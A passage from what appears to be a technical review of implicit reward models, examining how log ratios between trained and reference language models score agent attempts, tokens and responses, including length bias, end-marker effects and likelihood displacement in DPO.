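In the paper's token-level example, an airline agent correctly refuses to cancel a booking. The final model's log-probability is low for the correct tool calls, but progress advantage is positive for them and for most of the phrases about the cancellation rules. Oh and colleagues interpret this as awareness of the goal. But the ratios for the tool calls would also be positive if the base model rarely wrote tool calls in this format, whether or not the calls were useful.

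### Does clipping replace the penalty?

Many training methods have no explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model and rely instead on clipping, which limits how far an update can usefully change a token's probability. Oh and colleagues argue that progress advantage also applies to these methods. Their Proposition 2 assumes that every token's probability ratio between the trained policy and the reference model stays between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The KL divergence between the two is then at most about $\varepsilon^2/2$.

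PPO's clipping does not enforce that assumption, because it compares the current policy with the one that generated the latest batch of responses, which changes throughout training. If a token's probability rose by 20% in each of ten batches, it would be about six times as high as in the reference model. Clipping also does not strictly limit even a single update, since it only removes the incentive to move further from that earlier policy.

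Staying close to the reference model doesn't by itself make the log ratio an advantage. Suppose the proposition's limit held, and consider one prefix with fixed Q-values. The policy with the highest average Q-value would raise the probabilities of the better tokens to the upper limit and lower those of the worse tokens to the lower limit, with half the reference probability in each group. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, nearly every log ratio would be 0.182 or −0.223, which would show which group a token was in but not how good it was. The proposition therefore doesn't extend the exact result to clipped training, and the case for using these models has to come from experiments.

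### Choosing among eight attempts

In the main experiment, each model made eight attempts at every task, and progress advantage selected one. The benchmarks cover multi-turn tool calls (BFCLv4), online shopping (WebShop), general tasks with tools (AgentDojo) and airline customer service (τ²-bench Airline). Each cell gives the success rate for Gemma 4 4B, then for Qwen3.5 9B. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and the last column counts a task as solved if any of the eight attempts succeeded:

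| Benchmark | Greedy decoding | Average of eight | Progress advantage | Any of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4 | 19.0, 42.5 | 17.5, 38.5 | 19.0, 42.5 | 22.0, 48.0 |
| WebShop | 32.0, 21.0 | 41.6, 26.4 | 45.0, 42.0 | 53.0, 49.0 |
| AgentDojo | 48.5, 94.8 | 38.8, 89.0 | 43.3, 91.8 | 48.5, 94.8 |
| τ²-bench Airline | 34.0, 60.0 | 34.5, 64.8 | 48.0, 72.0 | 58.0, 78.0 |
| Average | 33.4, 54.6 | 33.1, 54.7 | 38.8, 62.1 | 45.4, 67.5 |

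Progress advantage achieved about half of the possible improvement over a random choice. The best trained reward model, ThinkPRM-14B, averaged only 33.6% and 54.9%, but its training data came from mathematics. All of progress advantage's gain over greedy decoding came from WebShop and the airline tasks. It only matched a single greedy attempt on BFCLv4 and did worse on AgentDojo.

Oh and colleagues compared progress advantage with AgentPRM, a reward model trained for WebShop, on that task. Among attempts by Qwen2.5 7B, AgentPRM selected a successful one for 33% of tasks and progress advantage for 35%. They then trained the 7B model on WebShop with GRPO and a KL penalty, and scored the same kind of attempts using the log ratio between the model after and before this training. The success rate rose to 38%. Knowing the reference model may explain the gain, but it could also come from training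 on the task.

### Combining token scores

Each attempt contains many tokens grouped into steps, so scoring an attempt requires combining the token scores. Oh and colleagues tried 25 combinations, such as averaging the token scores in each step and then taking the lowest step score. Their main results use the best combination for each task. On BFCLv4 with Qwen3.5, averaging the token scores in the last step clearly worked best. For predicting success, the best rule on airline tasks averaged the highest token score from each step, while the best rule on retail tasks took the lowest token score in the last step.

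The theory does not predict that the highest token score should matter for airline tasks and the lowest for retail tasks. If the scores were exact advantages, the theory would justify adding them up. Oh and colleagues suggest that a retail task often depends on one final action, whereas an airline task is a longer negotiation. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

Choosing the best of 25 rules also inflates the reported scores unless the rule is chosen on one set of tasks and tested on another. With only 50 airline tasks, three lucky selections add 6 points. Oh and colleagues report that a fixed combination still beat the baselines, which suggests tuning does not explain the whole gain.

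### Predicting whether an attempt will succeed

The next test used one greedy attempt per task and asked whether the score separated successes from failures. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Self-Certainty is a baseline that measures how concentrated the final model's next-token probabilities are:

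| Domain and scorer | Gemma 4 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3 14B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, progress advantage | 0.865 | 0.720 | 0.739 | 0.799 |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.615 | 0.726 | 0.519 | 0.715 |
| Airline, Self-Certainty | 0.840 | 0.642 | 0.663 | 0.486 |
| Retail, progress advantage | 0.690 | 0.678 | 0.715 | 0.664 |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.852 | 0.899 | 0.864 | 0.656 |
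| Retail, Self-Certainty | 0.397 | 0.366 | 0.608 | 0.392 |

On the 114 retail tasks, the language-model judge did much better in three of the four comparisons. Progress advantage did better in most of the airline comparisons, but the uncertainty is large. Qwen3 14B solved only six of the 50 airline tasks, and resampling its attempts gave a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues do not claim a statistically significant improvement in general.

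This test also departs from the theory because it compares attempts at different tasks, and log ratios leave out how easy each task was to begin with. On the airline tasks, the average scores of successes and failures differed from the first steps, before the agent had made many decisions, so the score may partly reflect the kind of task the agent faced.

Across the eight combinations of model and domain, progress advantage, the log ratio between the final and reference models, had an average AUROC of 0.732. The final model's log-probability alone averaged 0.679, and the reference model's alone averaged 0.695. Each of these scores used its best rule for combining tokens, whereas Self-Certainty used a fixed rule and averaged only 0.55 in the main comparison. Tuning the rule for the final model's log-probability is therefore enough to close about 70% of the gap between Self-Certainty and progress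 advantage. Comparing the two models helps, but a reference model without the final stage of training already predicts success fairly well.

Another variant compares the average log-probabilities of the two models' most likely next tokens, giving no special weight to the token the agent wrote. Its average AUROC on the airline tasks was 0.732, compared with 0.781 for the standard score. Much of the ability to predict success therefore doesn't depend on scoring the agent's token specifically. Scoring that token matters more for selecting among eight attempts, where the variant averaged 34.1% for Gemma 4 and 58.1% for Qwen3.5, well below the standard score.

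The ratio also carried over to text by other models. Gemma 4's checkpoint pair predicted success with an AUROC of 0.754 for Qwen3.5's airline attempts and 0.727 for Qwen3's, close to what those models' own pairs achieved. (Log ratios between unrelated base models raise further questions about what such scores measure.)

### Finding the decisive error

The most direct test of step credit uses Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed attempts by teams of agents running on GPT-4o. Annotators marked the earliest critical error in each attempt, and the step with the lowest progress advantage served as the predicted error. On the benchmark's attempts by a hand-designed agent team, this method performed comparably to AgenTracer, a model trained on about 2,500 failed attempts with labelled steps. The variant based on the most likely tokens sometimes did better with Gemma 4, even though locating an error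 should depend on what the agent wrote.

Matching a specialised model without step labels is a useful result, but the task was hard for every method. Even an exact advantage can be lowest some steps after the decisive mistake. The benchmark contains only failed attempts, so the test cannot measure how often the lowest-scoring step in a successful attempt would look like an error.

### How much does the right reference matter?

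Oh and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on two puzzle games for 200 steps with a PPO-based method, so the true reference was the Instruct model. For each of 64 new puzzles, they then sampled 128 attempts and selected the one with the highest average score. They combined scores the same way throughout.

In Sokoban, where every move has a predictable result, the true reference led to a successful choice on every puzzle. With the pretrained base model as the reference instead, selection beat random selection by only 4.1 points. A reference made by averaging the weights of the base and final models recovered about 60% of the gap between the base model and the true reference. These results are the paper's strongest evidence for the theory, although the test did not include the final model's log-probability alone.

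In FrozenLake, the intended move succeeds only 80% of the time. All three references improved on random selection by similar amounts but remained far from the best possible choice. Oh and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to random transitions. This fits the derivation, since the log ratio leaves out luck. A score that estimated the value of the state the player reached could account for it.

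Averaging weights was less successful outside this controlled test. On the airline tasks with Qwen3.5, simple averages mostly made the score worse at predicting success. TIES, a merging method designed to reduce interference between models, usually made it better. One possible reason is that some merged models are closer than the base model to the unpublished checkpoint where reinforcement learning started.

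Feng and colleagues' distillation method uses an earlier version of the teacher as the reference. They repeated their experiment with a second pair of checkpoints from a different training pipeline. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 48.3% to 59.0% for Qwen3 1.7B and from 56.3% to 61.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model. They credited each token with only its own log ratio, not later ones, which would be valid if the ratio were an exact advantage. These gains show that the ratio can guide training when the earlier checkpoint is known, but they don't test whether it can be used to find the step that went wrong.

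## Do implicit rewards track quality or surface features of the text?

Implicit rewards track both quality and surface features, and the balance depends on the text. When responses are worded like the training data, the rewards usually rank the better one higher, but a paraphrase can reverse the ranking. Long answers from the trained policy also tend to score well because of their length. Most of this evidence comes from rewards summed over whole responses. Separate studies of single tokens found that end markers, very rare tokens and opening words can receive extreme scores for reasons largely unrelated to quality.

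### The same model with two kinds of reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit and explicit reward models that started from the same language model and trained on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit model computes its reward with a linear head, which takes a weighted sum of the hidden representation (the list of numbers the network produces for the text so far). The implicit model's reward is $\beta$ times the log ratio of the response.

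They repeated this with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of pairs that each reward ranked correctly. UltraFeedback consists of general chat, and RewardMATH of correct and incorrect math solutions:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
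| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Math from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The log ratio did worse than the other method on new wordings of familiar material, but about 10 points better when a model trained on chat judged math and code. The last row gives little evidence about either method, because both were close to guessing. The evidence for an advantage under a change of domain therefore comes from only one of the two training sets, and Razin and colleagues do not settle its cause.

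Two other differences between the methods also did not explain the gap. The log ratio depends on the hidden representations of every prefix, while the explicit head uses only the final one, and only the log ratio subtracts a reference model's log-probability. Experiments tested these differences by training explicit heads on all the intermediate representations and log-ratio models without a reference.

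### How one update spreads to other responses

The explanation that Razin and colleagues favour comes from asking how training on one pair changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They simplify by holding the hidden representations $h$ fixed. For the explicit model, one small gradient step then changes the reward by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta g\,\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y^w) - h(x,y^l)\big\rangle.$$

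Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that grows when the model ranks the pair badly. The reward of $\bar y$ rises if its representation is more similar to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. The exact words affect the reward only through the representation, and sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar representations.

For the log ratio, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in $\bar y$ with a token in one of the training responses:

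$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta g \beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,j} c_{kj}(y^w)\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y_{<k}),\, h(x,y^w_{<j})\big\rangle - \sum_{k,j} c_{kj}(y^l)\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y_{<k}),\, h(x,y^l_{<j})\big\rangle\Big].$$

The coefficient depends on which tokens the two responses contain:

$$c_{kj}(v) = \mathbf{1}[\bar y_k = v_j] - \pi_\theta(\bar y_k \mid x, v_{<j}) - \pi_\theta(v_j \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi_\theta(a \mid x,v_{<j}).$$

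If the two tokens are identical, the coefficient is positive, and similar contexts help the new response as they do with an explicit head. If the tokens differ, the coefficient can be negative. This is most likely when each token would have been plausible in the other's place, as is typical of synonyms.

For example, suppose a model must answer a prompt with one token and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.3, "No" 0.1 and "Never" 0.1. The model is trained to prefer "Yes" to "No". A small step that raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "No" by 0.1 changes their log-probabilities by about +0.06 and −0.14. Because the probabilities must still add up to one, the log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" both fall by about 0.04, even though "Sure" agrees with "Yes" and "Never" contradicts it.

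### Unseen tokens and paraphrases

The theorem on unseen tokens proves this tie. It assumes that every training response is a single token, the hidden representations stay fixed, and both kinds of model can fit the training pairs perfectly. The softmax denominators cancel in the loss, so training changes only the output weights of tokens that appear in the pairs. Two tokens that never appeared keep their original logits, so their log ratios are equal at any prompt and the log-ratio model ranks such pairs with an accuracy of exactly 50%. After enough training, a model with an explicit reward head correctly ranks every pair that a maximum-margin separator fitted to the training representations would rank correctly. That could be all of the pairs or very few, depending on the representations.

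The assumptions are narrow, since real responses share most of their tokens with the training data and ordinary training also changes the hidden representations. To test whether the effect persists without them, Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters of four small models on longer responses. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit head again had an accuracy of 1, while the log ratio's accuracy was 0.022 on training prompts and 0.019 on new ones.

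A score near zero is more surprising than one near one half, because it means the log-ratio models consistently gave higher rewards to paraphrases of the rejected answers. The models still distinguished agreement from disagreement, since reversing their output would have made them almost perfect. Training can produce this reversal because raising the probability of one way of agreeing can lower the probability of others. But with only eight training sentences, the size of the reversal may depend heavily on their particular wording, and the gap was much smaller on paraphrases of UltraFeedback.

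### Checking answers that the model cannot write

Razin and colleagues prove that a log-ratio model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to produce them. Some researchers had suggested that the gap might also arise because the model has to learn both, since raising a response's log ratio makes the model more likely to write it. But a model can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin of $\delta$ while its total probability of answering correctly grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta = 0.1$, that factor is 2.7. If the reference model answers correctly once in a billion attempts, a model that ranks answers perfectly may do so fewer than three times in a billion.

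They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A log-ratio model built on Pythia 1B told valid from invalid routes with an accuracy of 0.993 on new networks, slightly above the explicit head's 0.980, but it generated no valid routes. This fits the earlier finding that training implicit process reward models made them better at selecting math solutions but often worse at writing them. The task also suits the log ratio because valid and invalid routes are orderings of the same points, so wording gives no clue and no tokens are unseen.

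### Earlier evidence on new data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the log ratio generalizes less well than an explicit reward model. They trained both on the same preference dataset, using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on held-out data from the training source, and in over 90% on data from other sources. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the log ratio's accuracy was 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower.

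The two papers disagree about familiar data, where Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback. Their results on new domains are also mixed. The log ratio did worse when Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles, so a change of topic doesn't reliably favour it.

The weaker ranking also made further training less effective. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO, in which a reward model labelled fresh responses to new prompts. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit labels, but only to 11.1% with log-ratio labels.

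### Length

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, but a longer response does not necessarily get a larger total. For an exactly optimal policy, the total equals the response's reward minus a constant for the prompt, whatever the length. If totals rise with length under such a policy, the reward itself is higher for longer responses. With an imperfect policy, small errors in the log ratios may also be adding up. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that the sum does favour long responses, because extra tokens inflate the margin when the preferred response is much longer, and DPO underestimates its quality when it is shorter.

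Whether the total log ratio rises or falls with length depends on which model wrote the text, because log ratios average above zero on the trained policy's own tokens and below zero on the reference model's. With averages of +0.02 and −0.02 throughout, for example, doubling a response from 200 tokens to 400 would raise the expected total from 4 to 8 if the policy wrote it, and lower it from −4 to −8 if the reference model did. This may explain why *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* found that DPO's reward was almost unrelated to length on preference data but strongly related to it on the policy's own answers.

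*LaSeR* (2025) shows this effect in long reasoning. It plots the running log ratio for 32 solutions to one competition problem, written by the reasoning model Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, with its base model as the reference. All 32 curves rise with the number of tokens, and longer solutions tend to finish higher. Wrong solutions to such problems are usually longer than correct ones, so ranking by the total log ratio could favour the wrong ones. This is only one problem, but the rise is what we would expect from the arithmetic above.

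The preference for longer text also appears when developers use DPO rewards to label new data. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), responses that won on the log ratio were on average 1,031 characters longer than those that lost. Subtracting a length penalty changed the difference to −21 characters. Training on the uncorrected labels would teach the next model to write even longer answers. A small initial preference can also grow. In the dialogue data used in *Disentangling Length from Quality*, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet DPO nearly doubled the length of the model's answers within the first tenth of an epoch.

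Another remedy is to average the log ratios over the response, as *Limite 1B* (2026) does in its version of the DPO loss. This puts long and short responses on the same scale, but it can't correct how credit is divided among the tokens of a finished response, because dividing every token's score by the same number leaves their ranking unchanged.

### What a wrong total implies about tokens

A response's total log ratio is the sum of its token scores, so a wrong total means at least one token score is wrong, though token errors can also cancel and leave the total right. For example, if the log ratio ranks the worse of two responses higher, at least one token score must be wrong, because exact advantages would make the totals differ by exactly the difference in reward. The ranking doesn't show which score is wrong. The paraphrase test supports the same kind of inference. Two phrasings of equal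 quality can correctly divide their credit differently, since some words are more predictable than others under the reference model, but their totals should match.

The implicit reward can rank two responses correctly without being accurate for each token, because large errors on individual tokens can cancel out or be smaller than the margin between the responses. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained Mistral 7B with several values of $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.005 raised the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs from 75.1% to 76.6%, but it also made token probabilities more extreme, and the model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 16.3 to 12.4. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes the related point that length can distort the size of rewards without changing enough rankings to affect benchmark results.

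Tests that score only whole responses also can't distinguish a small bias on every token from a large error on one. A preference for longer answers could come from slightly inflated scores throughout a long answer, or from a heavy penalty on the token that ends a short one. Telling these apart requires looking at the scores of individual tokens.

### The end marker and other extreme tokens

For each token in the vocabulary, Liu and colleagues averaged the log ratio between the DPO model and its reference model over UltraFeedback's validation responses. Most tokens had become somewhat less likely, while a small group had changed far more. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-response token had the largest drop in likelihood. Lower values of $\beta$ made this drop larger and the model's answers longer.

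An average log ratio of −10 means a token has become about 22,000 times less likely. DPO's penalty doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the response as a whole. One such token can outweigh the rest of the response. For example, 200 tokens with an average log ratio of 0.02 add up to 4, and an end marker at −10 brings the total to −6. Whether a program includes the end marker could then decide whether the answer scores above or below zero.

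A low score for the end marker can be correct. Read as an advantage, the score means that continuing would have been better than stopping, which is true when an answer breaks off too early. The marker's probability also differed between preferred and rejected responses, and by more under DPO than under a similar loss without a reference model, so it carries some information about quality. But a penalty on nearly every ending looks more like a general preference for longer text, and a search for the worst token in an answer would repeatedly return the end marker.

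Another problem is that very rare tokens can get extreme rewards. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) treated the log ratio between two unrelated models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, as a reward that would turn one into the other. They asked both models to name the greatest thing ever in one word and scored every token in the shared vocabulary. Raw log ratios gave extreme scores to "junk" tokens that neither model would ever produce. For example, a token with a probability of $10^{-12}$ under one model and $10^{-8}$ under the other has a log ratio of 9.2, while a sensible answer with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 has a log ratio of only 1.1.

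Their solution multiplies the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities $p$ and $q$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

The junk token now scores about 0.00000005 and the sensible answer 0.44. To test the measure, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to favour ten words about authority, then tried to recover those words by comparing the model before and after. The weighted score recovered them better than any alternative they tried. When they used it to compare Llama with Gemma, "Freedom" ranked as the answer that most distinguished Llama. At Gemma's end of the list, the marker for bold text ranked above every word, including "Love", which came second.

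Junk tokens should matter less for DPO, where the two models are closely related and the tokens being scored come from actual responses. They could still matter when the responses come from another model. The weighting works poorly for error detection because errors are often improbable and so get little weight. In the earlier example of a false salary, "38" had a log ratio of 0.07 and "250" had −3.33. After weighting, "38" scores 0.065 and "250" only −0.002, which makes the error almost undetectable. The weighted scores also do not sum to the log ratio of the response.

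### Position

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that a DPO model diverges most from its reference model on the early tokens of a response, and less on later ones. They also trained explicit reward models on truncated responses. On one dataset, RewardBench accuracy was 75.9% with full responses, 76.4% with the first 40% of each response and 69.9% with the first 25%. On another, keeping only the first half raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2%.

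So the opening is often enough to tell which response people preferred. This fits the earlier finding that DPO's prefix sums are informative by the halfway point. But the opening may not have caused the preference, because a polite or well-organised first sentence may come from the model that wrote the better answer. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated responses may improve benchmark results while moving models further from what people value.

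Large early scores also have a mechanical cause. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) shows that models are much less certain about the first tokens of a response than about later ones, which have more context to narrow them down. Opening words therefore have a higher maximum positive score. With $\beta = 1$, an opening word with a reference probability of 0.1 can gain up to about 2.3, but a later word with a reference probability of 0.9 can gain only about 0.1. A table of the highest-scoring tokens will tend to contain opening words even if the step that made the answer correct came near the end.

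### Why preferred responses become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, while the gap between them grows. *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows the same drop on test data, so it isn't confined to the training pairs.

Rafailov and colleagues explain part of this with the identity behind TDPO's credits. At any prefix, the average implicit reward of tokens drawn from the reference model is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which starts at zero and turns negative as soon as the two models differ. In the first example of DPO, with two equally likely responses, the optimal log ratios were 0.380 and −0.620, which average −0.120. The better response still became more likely, because the identity forces down only the average over what the reference model would write.

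Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference. If that model reproduced the distribution of preferred responses exactly, they would be samples from it, and their average log ratio would have to become negative. Consistent with this, Rafailov and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected Reddit summaries declined with fine-tuning first, while those of preferred summaries stayed above zero without it. But their conclusion that the rewards must go down is too strong for real models, because fine-tuning matches the distribution of preferred responses only approximately.

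A preferred response can have a negative total log ratio, which is another reason not to treat zero as the line between good and bad tokens. If a preferred response of 50 tokens has a total log ratio of −5, its tokens average −0.1, so a rule that treats tokens with negative scores as mistakes would flag much of a good answer.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives another reason why a good response can lose probability. To a first approximation, a DPO step raises a response's probability only if people prefer it more often than the model predicts. If a response wins 80% of its comparisons and the model predicts 90%, training lowers its probability, even though people usually prefer that response.

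### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of a preferred response. They consider it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They studied it in the simplest possible setting, with one prompt and two single-token responses, where each response's score is also its token's score.

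When OLMo 1B was trained with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The log ratio was then about −4.4 for "No", lower still for "Never", and positive for "Yes". The implicit reward was therefore higher for "No" than for "Never", as intended, but "Yes", which means the opposite, had the highest reward of the three. In other runs the result was harmless. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", most of its probability moved from "Yes" to variants such as lowercase "yes".

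The cause is how the network turns a hidden representation into logits. A token's logit is the inner product of its own vector with the hidden representation. Training on a pair moves the representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and their vectors are (1, 0.5) and (1.2, −0.5), while "Yes" is (−1, 0.6). The first number represents negation. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.2, 1), in which the negation they share has mostly cancelled. Adding this difference to the representation raises the logit of "No" by 0.3 and that of "Yes" by 0.8. Pairs of similar tokens are therefore risky to train on, because training can raise the logit of a token with the opposite meaning more than that of the preferred token.

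For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES. If $H^w$ and $H^l$ are the sums of the hidden representations along the preferred and rejected responses, the score is $\langle H^w, H^l\rangle - \|H^w\|^2$. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement in their experiments. When Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, displacement lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this drop more effectively than adding a fine-tuning term that keeps preferred responses likely.

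These results limit how much the reference model can explain, since displacement also occurred without prior fine-tuning. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including limited model capacity and the squeezing effect described by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland. In squeezing, training lowers the probability of unlikely tokens in rejected responses, and the freed probability goes to whichever token was already most likely. These causes are compatible, and the identity holds regardless of which ones apply. But squeezing matters for error detection because it could produce sharpening that would give the false salary a low score merely for being improbable.

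Changing the loss can limit the fall in the log ratios of preferred responses. SquaredPO, the variant in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), kept them fairly stable over four epochs, while DPO pushed them steadily lower. Adding a fine-tuning term can also keep them stable, but nearly all of the reward margin may then come from making rejected responses less likely. This happened in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which combines such a term with length-averaged DPO. The reward of preferred responses stayed between −0.072 and 0.052, while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2. A strongly negative token in such a model may be a mistake or a harmless word that was common in the rejected responses.
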